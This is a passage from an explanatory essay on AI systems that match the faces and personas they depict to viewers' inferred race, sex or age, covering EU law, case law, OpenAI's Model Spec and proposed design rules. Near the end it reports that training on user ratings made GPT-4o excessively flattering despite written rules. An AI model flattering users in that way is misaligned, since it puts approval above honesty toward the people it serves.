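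A shop that guesses customers' sex to choose its models has the same problem, and its case may be weaker because customers don't know about the guess. Although a realistic model, unlike a greeting, has to look like somebody, the shop could show everyone the same mixture of models, which would be as workable as the generic greeting. The judgment requires a company that personalises by sex to explain why a less intrusive option wouldn't do, but it doesn't ban all such personalisation.

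The GDPR also lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, which should include any stored estimate of their sex or age. They can have errors corrected and stop the company from using their data for direct marketing. These rights are much less useful against an optimiser, which may hold no estimate of sex or age.

### Using the guess in an advertisement

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special category data, such as a guess about a viewer's ethnicity. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone's characteristics. The ban applies even if the viewer consents.

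No court seems to have decided whether the ban covers a platform that shows everyone the same offer but chooses the face according to the viewer's guessed race. It probably does, because each viewer still receives an advertisement based on a profile. The ban doesn't cover advertisements based on sex or on an adult's age. Platforms must not show profile-based advertisements to users they are reasonably certain are minors, whatever trait the profile contains. The rules exempt platforms run by very small businesses and don't cover a shop's own website if it carries no content from other people.

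Platforms have to tell users the main factors that determined who would see an advertisement, but this information could leave out how the face in the advertisement was chosen. If a shoe company targets all of Belgium, a truthful notice could read "people in Belgium", even though a separate process chose which face each viewer saw.

The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta doesn't display its chronological feed prominently, and the app returns to the profiled feed after the user closes it. A setting to turn off demographic matching in images would achieve little if it worked the same way.

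Stricter rules have applied to political advertising since October 2025. Advertisers can use personal data to target people online only if they collected the data from those people and got their separate, explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Even then, they can't profile people using special category data. The rules cover automated delivery as well as deliberate targeting, so a campaign couldn't avoid them by letting a platform decide which voters saw Black volunteers in its ads and which saw white ones. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

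### Manipulation and faces under the AI Act

The AI Act bans a short list of practices and applies to assistants and shops as well as platforms. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments published in July 2026 added bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but no ban on matching the people depicted to the viewer.

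One of the AI Act's original bans covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A secretly matched face in a bank advertisement may be manipulative in the philosophical sense but fall far short of this test. A matched face that helped sell pensioners a ruinous investment would come much closer to meeting it.

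Another ban covers systems that exploit a weakness arising from someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Act's preamble lists ethnic minorities among the people whose situation can make them vulnerable. A companion persona that posed as a fellow immigrant to get a lonely user to hand over savings could therefore break this rule. The Act does not ban ordinary targeted advertising as such. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission treats such advertising as outside the separate ban on social scoring, subject to conditions.

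The third relevant ban forbids systems from using biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice, to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation. An assistant that analysed a user's stored photographs to label her South Asian would probably break this rule. If it made the same guess from her surname, only the GDPR would restrict it. The Act exempts sorting that is a strictly necessary part of another service. One example in its preamble is a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on themselves.

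The ban also may not cover the technique that Bailenson and colleagues used on voters, because a system could blend features from a viewer's photograph into a generated face without categorizing the viewer.

### What companies have to disclose

The AI Act allows companies to sort people by sex or age from their faces, but a company must tell people when it does this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a notice at the entrance to an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. The notice doesn't have to explain why the company sorts people. A shopper could read that a screen estimates her age without learning that it uses the estimate to choose an older model to show her. Data protection law may require the shop to tell her more.

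Other disclosure duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to AI unless this is obvious. Companies that make image generators must add machine-readable marks to the output. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Minor edits don't need a mark, but the Commission lists changing a person's skin colour as an edit that does.

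People can't see a machine-readable mark, so businesses must also visibly label "deep fakes". The Act defines these as realistic content that resembles existing people, objects or events and would falsely seem authentic. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets this to include a generated model who resembles nobody in particular, as long as such a person could plausibly exist. Its examples of content that needs an ordinary label include a teleshopping video in which simulated consumers use a product. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could read the definition more narrowly.

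Whoever decides whether and how to use the AI is responsible for labeling the picture. A brand that commissions an agency but has no say over its use of AI isn't responsible, and neither is a platform that only displays somebody else's picture. If a platform replaced the human model in a brand's picture on its own initiative, as Snag said Meta did, the platform would probably have to label the result. Viewers can't tell from the European labels, or from the American ones, that a system matched the person in the picture to them.

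### When a difference becomes discrimination

The Race Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, requires each member state to ban by law discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in jobs, education, housing, and goods and services offered to the public. A business can rarely justify direct discrimination (disparate treatment). A rule with a disparate impact counts as indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

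In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice applied these rules to a practice that affected a whole neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company normally put meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them six or seven metres up because, it said, residents tampered with them. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop there, couldn't read her meter. She wasn't Roma, but she complained of ethnic discrimination.

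The Court held that she could bring the claim, because the Directive also protects people who suffer alongside the group a measure is aimed at. Treating the whole district this way would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but described the practice as offensive and stigmatising. It also held that national law can't require victims to show they lost a legal right or a legitimate interest.

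That last point helps anyone who objects to a matched picture, but she must still show that the company treated her less favourably. The high meters in *CHEZ* kept residents from checking their bills and implied that they were thieves, whereas a friendly picture of a doctor does neither. Pictures that repeatedly showed one group as cleaners would be easier to challenge, because the court took stigma into account.

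In a later case, *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born outside the EU and the Nordic countries for extra proof of identity. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because someone's country of birth isn't enough on its own to establish their ethnic origin. A company that varied pictures based on a single proxy for ethnicity would cite this judgment, and its critics would cite *CHEZ*. The outcome would probably depend on why the company chose the proxy.

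Once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it didn't discriminate. A well-run paired-account test could supply those facts.

The 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services expressly exempts the content of media and advertising. A shop that deliberately shows female models to women and male models to men therefore doesn't break this directive. The exemption doesn't extend to the price or quality of the product. The race directive has no such exemption. EU law also bans age discrimination at work, but a 2008 proposal to extend that ban to shops and other services has never become law. Individual countries can adopt stricter rules than EU law requires.

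### The Dutch decision on Meta's job ads

The exemption for advertising content didn't help Meta in a Dutch case about job advertisements, because jobs come under separate equality rules. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed these advertisements to Facebook users in the Netherlands, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's Policy Changes on Gender-Based Discrimination in Its Advertising Model*. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a women's rights group, brought the case with the campaign organisation Global Witness.

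HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that Meta's algorithm mainly showed typically female jobs to women and typically male jobs to men. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that the Institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

The Institute's decisions aren't legally binding, and this one was about who saw an advertisement, not whose face was in it. The decision still matters when optimisation produces the matching, because a company that must monitor its results can't defend them as unintended. France's equality watchdog reached a similar conclusion about Meta's job advertisements later in 2025, according to RAIBL's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm*. The AI Act classes systems that place targeted job advertisements as high-risk, but the 2026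 amendments postponed the resulting duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

Monitoring by sex is fairly easy, because many users state it. Monitoring by race is harder, since the company may need the very data that Article 9 protects. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows companies to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, including those likely to lead to illegal discrimination. The company must:

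- show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work;
- restrict access to the data, limit their reuse and keep them from other parties;
- delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their storage period ends;
- record why it needed them.

The amendment permits this kind of check but doesn't require it. It might allow a system like Meta's Variance Reduction System in Europe, although estimating race for as long as advertisements run would be hard to reconcile with the duty to delete.

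A company might also cite the amendment to defend the matching itself. If its image model drew almost only white people by default, the company could argue that showing Black viewers Black faces corrects a bias. That argument should fail, because the company could correct the default for everyone without using data about any viewer.

### A French postcode and a clothing shop

Nadia Lemaire lives in Saint-Denis, just north of Paris, where many residents have immigrant backgrounds. She buys a coat from a large online clothing shop and enters her postcode for delivery. On her next visit, the shop's AI-generated models are mostly Black. Customers in Neuilly-sur-Seine, a wealthy suburb a few miles away, see the same clothes at the same prices, but on mostly white models.

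A postcode can predict race where people of different backgrounds live in separate areas, but the French census records nationality and country of birth, not race. The shop has therefore probably made a rough guess that areas with more immigrants have more Black customers. If 400 of its 1,000 customers in Saint-Denis are Black, the other 600, including Lemaire, who is white, see models chosen for somebody else.

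If the shop used the postcode to estimate ethnicity, it would probably need her explicit consent under Article 9 of the GDPR. The GDPR also restricts reusing the postcode, which the shop collected for delivery, for an unrelated purpose. The risk is more serious under French criminal law, where storing data that directly or indirectly reveal someone's ethnic origin, without their express consent or another legal ground, carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The shop would struggle to defend a "likely ethnicity" field in its customer database, though not a delivery address on its own.

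If Lemaire consented, the shop could use the guess on its own website, because the ban on profile-based advertisements applies only to platforms. If the shop ran the pictures as advertisements on Instagram, Instagram couldn't use the guess even with Lemaire's consent. The AI Act's bans wouldn't stop the shop, since a postcode isn't biometric and a picture of a coat is unlikely to cause significant harm. But the shop would probably have to label the models as AI-generated. It would also have to check that the generated coat looks like the real one, because a picture that misleads customers about a product can also be a deep fake.

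Lemaire could still complain of discrimination. Like Nikolova, she lives in a district that a company treats differently because of who most of the residents there are, and she doesn't have to be Black to object. France also bans discrimination based on where people live, so she might not need to prove a link with ethnicity. But she can buy the same coat at the same price, which weakens her claim. She would have a much better claim if customers in Saint-Denis also saw fewer expensive coats, missed a discount or had to pay before delivery.

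Suppose instead that the shop never estimated ethnicity, and an optimiser learned which models sold the most coats in each postcode. Lemaire would see the same page. The shop would have a stronger but still uncertain defence under Article 9, and she would probably have to argue indirect discrimination. If the shop then measured the pattern and kept it because it sold more coats, the shop would find it harder to claim that ethnicity had nothing to do with its choice.

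The shop could avoid most of these problems by showing the same mix of models throughout France, or by letting customers choose a model. If Lemaire picked a Black model because the coat looked better on that model, the shop should save the choice as a display setting, not as a fact about Lemaire.

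## Rules for assistants, image models and ad generators

The law leaves companies a good deal of freedom over a picture that isn't used to sell anything or to treat anyone worse, such as a drawing of a doctor. A developer still has to decide what its system does when the viewer hasn't said who should appear. There are at least five rules it could adopt.

### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is never to use viewer traits. Anyone can check whether a company follows it, because in a paired-account test the pictures should differ only by chance. Privacy campaigners would defend the rule, and so would people who think that guessing someone's race wrongs them even when the guess is right. But a strict version would stop an assistant from drawing its user as an astronaut, or showing her a rash on skin like hers. The rule also would not change the model's default, even if that already favours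 white users.

Another rule is to use only what the viewer states or requests. It appeals to anyone who thinks people should control how others see them, and the art gallery experiment suggests that viewers mind the use of stated information less than the use of inferred information. But viewers may state things for other purposes. Price gave his age to get pension advice, not to choose the patient in a picture. Statements also go out of date, as the Axios reporter found when ChatGPT drew her wearing a wedding ring. A better rule would count a statement only if the viewer made it for the picture or agreed to its use in pictures.

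Asking when it matters avoids both problems, but questions are annoying. If time were the only cost, a question would be worthwhile whenever:

chance that the viewer rejects the picture > time to answer the question ÷ time to fix the picture

If a question takes five seconds to answer and a wrong picture takes a minute to fix, the assistant should ask when the chance of a rejected guess is above 1 in 12, or about 8%. Most people who want a doctor for a slide show would accept any plausible doctor, so the assistant should just draw one. Someone who asks for a portrait of herself without supplying a photograph will very probably reject a guess, so the assistant should ask her first. Being drawn as the wrong race is also worse for her than losing a minute, which is a reason to set the threshold lower. The rule is little use in advertising, where the viewer hasn't asked for anything.

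A company could also adapt pictures to a viewer's locale but not to the individual. Governments would support this. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that they consistently ask for AI that suits their own countries. OpenAI allows localisation to change language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". That limit matters for pictures, because a hundred drawings of doctors also suggest who the country's doctors are. A government that wanted every doctor drawn as a man from the largest ethnic group would be asking for more than a change of tone. Adapting to locale also does little for minorities within a country, and a company that narrowed the locale to a postcode would be guessing the viewer's race.

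The last option is to infer traits and let people opt out. Advertising platforms have an obvious interest in this rule, but it could also help the many people who never open their settings and would get nothing from a system that waits for instructions. However, people can't opt out of a guess they don't know about, and the errors fall mostly on minorities, as they did with the surname-and-address method. In the EU, a company that guesses ethnicity will usually need explicit consent, so an opt-out wouldn't be enough.

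### How Pinterest lets users choose

Pinterest shows how a company can tailor pictures of people without guessing who is looking. Its *Introducing More Inclusive Beauty Searches* describes a tool that lets someone searching for eyeshadow, for example, tap a range of skin tones to narrow the results. Many users had already been typing in a tone. According to Social Media Today, nearly 60% of the top 100 skin-related search terms included one, such as "olive skin".

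Pinterest's skin-tone filter uses only one trait, which matters for make-up, and doesn't require the user's race. Users can also pick a tone that isn't their own, perhaps to do a friend's make-up. Pinterest later added a similar filter for body types in fashion and wedding searches, as RetailBoss reported. Google also lets users choose among photo filters, which it evaluated on a range of skin tones.

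Letting users choose a skin tone doesn't rule out inference, because a system can also base guesses on what they choose. Glossy's *Pinterest is using AI to filter beauty searches by skin tone* describes an early version of the filter with four palettes. A spokeswoman said that the algorithm also tracked which images each user liked and viewed, and showed similar ones.

Pinterest also varies the skin tones in some results for people who haven't chosen a range. Social Media Today points out that this could make results less relevant if the closest matches to a search all show similar people. Partly to avoid this, Pinterest limited the practice to categories such as beauty, fashion and weddings. Varying skin tones is easier for an image generator, which can draw the same eyeshadow on any skin, than for a search engine, which has to use existing pictures.

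### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. Each instruction has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. Users can override a "user" rule by saying so, and hints can be enough to override a "guideline".

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes "Uphold fairness" a root rule. The rule requires the model to ignore "irrelevant details" and, when helping people make decisions, not to "show preference based on demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

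Two other examples are closer to the doctor's picture. In one, a user wearing traditional dress on video asks for dinner recipes. The model should ask what the user likes to eat. OpenAI calls it "presumptuous and potentially offensive" to suggest recipes from the culture the clothes seem to indicate. In the other, a user asks a voice assistant about Mount Everest, and the model must not adopt a Nepalese accent. It may change its accent only if the user asks, so it couldn't copy the user's accent on its own initiative either.

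By analogy, a model that shouldn't guess someone's dinner from their clothes shouldn't choose the face of a doctor in a picture from the user's surname. But the recipe rule is only a guideline, and OpenAI's December 2025 edition lets guidelines yield to "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history", according to the part reposted by CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers. Personalisation must never override anything above that level. A user's history may therefore change the face in a picture if OpenAI treats it as a matter of style, but not if OpenAI treats it as a matter of fairness. None of these examples shows which it is.

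A rule about depicted people would work well in between, as a user-level default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults, which include objectivity, change only when someone gives an explicit instruction. Hussain could then ask for a different doctor whenever she liked, but the system couldn't change him based on the emails in her inbox. The rule would have to cover the whole product, though. The same article notes that the *Model Spec* describes the model and not features such as memory, which is one of the easiest ways for a viewer's details to reach a picture.

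The newest edition is dated 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to the guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other topics, but none to the guidance on fairness, political targeting or accents.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported on 21 January that the company was moving away from training Claude on a simple list. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors for Claude to weigh. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand most situations well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself".

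A model that uses its own judgement can handle odd requests better than one that follows written rules, for example when asked to illustrate a novel about a family who hide their ethnicity. OpenAI replies that intelligence alone can't settle disagreements about values, and that the public needs written rules to argue over. The case for a written rule is particularly strong for matched pictures, because users see only their own and would rarely notice that a model had used its judgement differently for somebody else. With a written rule, a tester can compare the pictures that different accounts receive and report a breach.

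Advertising platforms mostly need a different kind of rule, because they choose who sees an ad as well as which pictures it uses. A limit on audiences, such as Meta's for housing, job and finance advertisers, doesn't by itself stop a platform from showing different faces to different people in the same audience.

### Six questions to ask in order

A developer could combine the better parts of these rules in a short procedure. The system, or the person designing it, asks:

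1. Did the viewer specify the person's traits? If so, follow the request.
2. Is the picture of the viewer? If so, use a photograph or description they have supplied for it, or ask for one.
3. Does the subject fix the traits? If so, follow the facts or the story.
4. Does a trait bear on the purpose? If so, show several versions, or ask about that trait and no other.
5. Does the picture advertise something in a legally protected area, such as housing, jobs or credit? If so, give every viewer the same pictures.
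6. Would the picture stop working if viewers knew how the system had chosen the person? If so, don't choose the person that way.

If the first four questions don't settle who appears, the system draws the person from a mixture that is the same for everyone in the country. The answers to questions 5 and 6 can override an earlier one when the requester and the viewer are different people. For example, a shoe company may choose to show a grandmother in its advertisement, but that doesn't entitle it to show grandmothers only to viewers a system infers to be old.

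### The procedure applied to eight requests

Suppose a user in Lagos asks for a picture of a doctor and gives no details. The first four questions don't help here, so the assistant uses the mixture for Nigeria and will nearly always draw a Black doctor. An Indian engineer living in Lagos gets the same mixture as any other user there. The assistant should go by the country the user has set, because using the phone's location would change the doctors whenever the user travelled. It shouldn't add traditional dress to make the doctor look more Nigerian. If the user mentions that the picture is for a hospital in Warsaw, the assistant should use the mixture for Poland instead.

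"Draw me at work" is different because the user is the subject. Without a photograph, the assistant should ask for one or for a description. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI also allows a "safe guess" when the user's intent is unclear, as long as the model states its assumptions where appropriate. A safe guess might be a view from behind, or gloved hands at a workbench, since bare hands would show a skin colour. Snyder's request was harder because she told ChatGPT to use everything it knew about her. That comes close to asking for a guess, and an assistant may make one if it says it is guessing.

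An image of a historical scene should reflect the evidence about who was there, regardless of who is viewing it. The crew of HMS Victory at Trafalgar was mostly British and Irish, with a few sailors from the Caribbean and elsewhere, so showing an entirely white crew would be slightly wrong and showing an evenly mixed one would be very wrong. If a theatre company asks for an all-Black crew for a poster, the system should provide one because the company has specified the traits.

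How to illustrate a dermatology leaflet depends on the fourth question. The clinic should show the condition on several skin tones or let the patient pick one, but it has no reason to match the patient's sex or age unless these affect how the condition looks, as when it looks different on a baby.

For a clothing shop, the relevant trait is usually size or shape. The shop can show everyone the same variety of models and add a filter like Pinterest's. A customer who always buys size 20 might well like to see a dress on a woman of that size, but she might equally resent finding that the shop had used her past orders to resize its models, or be buying for her sister. The shop can instead ask "See this on a size 20 model?", which she can answer with one tap.

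An advertisement for a flat to let fails the fifth question if its pictures vary by viewer. The landlord should show everyone the same rooms, either empty or with the same varied group of people. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a related example, in which a user asks for a roommate advertisement that says "No white people". The model should write the advertisement without that line, whereas under the February edition it was supposed to refuse altogether. The newer answer is more useful, but it deals with a written exclusion, and a landlord who asked for pictures of white tenants in one version and Black tenants in another wouldn't have written one.

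OpenAI also approves of a roommate advertisement that says "No Parents", although the Fair Housing Act protects family status. People choosing someone to share their own home may have more freedom than a landlord. A company building a tool for landlords shouldn't copy the example without legal advice.

A companion's life story should come from the user's request or from a fixed character that everyone can choose. If a woman asks for a companion who grew up in Lahore, she can have one, provided the company makes clear that the childhood is invented. The system shouldn't invent that childhood because of her surname. The sixth question helps here, because if she would feel less close to the companion after learning where its memories came from, the company was relying on her not knowing. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also had a root rule against relationships that weaken the user's "capacity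 or desire for meaningful human interactions". A well-matched companion could break that rule if it appeals to the user so much that she wants less contact with people, even though she requested the match.

A campaign that wants to show each voter group a different face should instead get a single advertisement, shown to everyone, with a mix of voters. A root rule in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of "specific individuals or demographic groups". OpenAI explains the rule as a restriction on messages aimed at particular audiences, which describes this plan well, although its examples involve words and a campaign might argue that swapping faces manipulates nobody.

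Political persuasion is also an exception to the first question. In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments rather than ones tailored to persuade him, because otherwise a campaign could pretend to be the voter it wanted to influence.

### Guessing age to protect minors

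Asking users their age works badly with children, because a 14-year-old who wants an adult service has a reason to lie. A system that guesses age from behaviour can catch some of those lies. This is the strongest argument for inferring a demographic trait without a request, but it supports restricting what a child can do, not choosing which faces to show.

Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users are under 18, and its system flags 90% of them along with 10% of the adults. It flags 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the flagged users are adults. That may be tolerable if a flag only turns on protections and an adult can easily have it removed, because missing a child could do much more harm than annoying an adult. If the service used the same flags to match the faces it shows to viewers' ages, half of the people shown teenagers would be adults, and the matching would not make anyone safer.

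OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, added on 18 December 2025, cover users aged 13 to 17. They bar immersive romantic role-play and call for extra care over image comparisons and "gendered appearance ideals". OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals. Showing a teenage girl a prettier, thinner version of herself would be hard to reconcile with these rules, so a guess that a viewer is 14 is a reason to turn matching off.

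The company should not use its guess about a person's age for advertising or any other personalisation. Otherwise a child-safety measure would supply the age data that the rest of the procedure tries to keep from influencing pictures. The company should also let adults correct a mistaken guess without giving more information than the check needs.

### What an optimiser may vary

Because an optimiser can match faces to viewers without inferring their demographics, the company has to restrict what the optimiser may change. It can adjust colours, layout and the order of the text based on each viewer's clicks, but it shouldn't use those clicks to choose the apparent race, sex, age or body size of the people shown.

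One way to do this is to fix each face's share in advance. If an advertiser approves four models, each appears a quarter of the time, at random, so that for every viewer:

P(face | viewer) = P(face)

The order of the steps matters. If the platform draws the face first and then predicts whether this viewer will click on it, the advertisement will win more auctions among people who like that face, as Kaplan and colleagues found. The platform should first decide whether to show the advertisement at all, using a prediction averaged over the approved faces:

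average prediction for a viewer = Σ (share of each face × predicted response to that face)

Only then should it draw the face.

In the two-cluster example, personalised pictures got 81 clicks from 1,000 viewers. If each viewer had an equal chance of seeing either picture, the 350 Black viewers would click 8% of the time on average and the other 650 would click 7% of the time. That makes 73.5 clicks, a loss of about 9%. Those click rates were invented, but a platform could easily measure the real loss. It could recover some of the lost clicks by optimising the rest of the advertisement, as the JD.com system did with backgrounds. Backgrounds need checking too, since a mosque or a golf course can reflect much the same guess about the viewer as a face does.

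A chatbot trained on user ratings could learn to match characters to users, whatever its written rules, if users gave higher ratings to stories about people like themselves. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' written rules, describes how OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o. In April 2025, an update made the model excessively flattering, although the *Model Spec* discouraged flattery. A developer should therefore repeat the paired-account test after each round of training on user feedback.

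### Records, notices and settings

To find out why a face appeared, a developer needs to know what the image model received. For each depicted person whose traits the viewer left open, the developer should record the rewritten prompt, the model version and the source of each trait: a request, an earlier statement, a guess or the default mixture. For an ad optimiser, it should also record which version of the ad each account saw. It can run paired tests with invented accounts, so it doesn't need to record viewers' race for them. It should delete the records fairly soon, because a long list of the faces someone has asked for may reveal their background.

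A useful notice would explain how the system chose the person and let the viewer change the choice. It could read, "You didn't say who the doctor should be, so we picked from our UK mixture." An advertisement could explain that it shows one of four models at random. Neither notice is likely to put anybody off, but "We chose this doctor because of your surname" might. If a company is reluctant to print that notice, its reluctance is a reason to doubt the practice.

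Any setting that matches depicted people to the viewer's demographics should be off until the viewer turns it on. When the viewer turns it off, the system should also stop using memory, prompt rewriting and old photographs to choose faces. A preference expressed in one product shouldn't carry over to another. For example, if a man likes to see coats on older models, an assistant shouldn't use that preference to give him an elderly companion.

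### A shared default, and Hussain's complaint about it

The best default is to show everyone in a country people drawn from the same published demographic mix, regardless of any guess about the individual viewer, and to let anyone ask for something else. The mortgage experiment suggests that advertisers would keep much of the benefit of varied faces.

Hussain could fairly object that the same rule burdens her more than it does Price. If his group makes up 80% of the mixture and hers makes up 5%, he will see about eight doctors like himself in ten pictures without asking. She will probably see none unless she asks, which means telling a company something about herself that Price never has to mention. The evidence also suggests that minority viewers gain the most from a match. A system that guessed her background would spare her the effort of asking, and with her name and her emails in Urdu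 it would probably guess right.

It would guess wrong much more often for other people in minorities, including her cousins who write only in English. That is a good reason not to guess, but it doesn't get Hussain pictures of doctors like her. The company can give small groups a larger share of the mixture than their share of the population. Raising hers from 5% to 15% would cut the chance that ten pictures include nobody like her from about 60% to 20%. The company can also ask every user, the first time they request a picture of a person, whether they have a preference about who appears. Price would get the question too, so Hussain wouldn't be singled out.

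She would still see fewer doctors like herself than Price does unless she answered. The alternative is an assistant that searches her emails for her ethnicity to spare her one question, and she can judge better than the company whether that is worth it.
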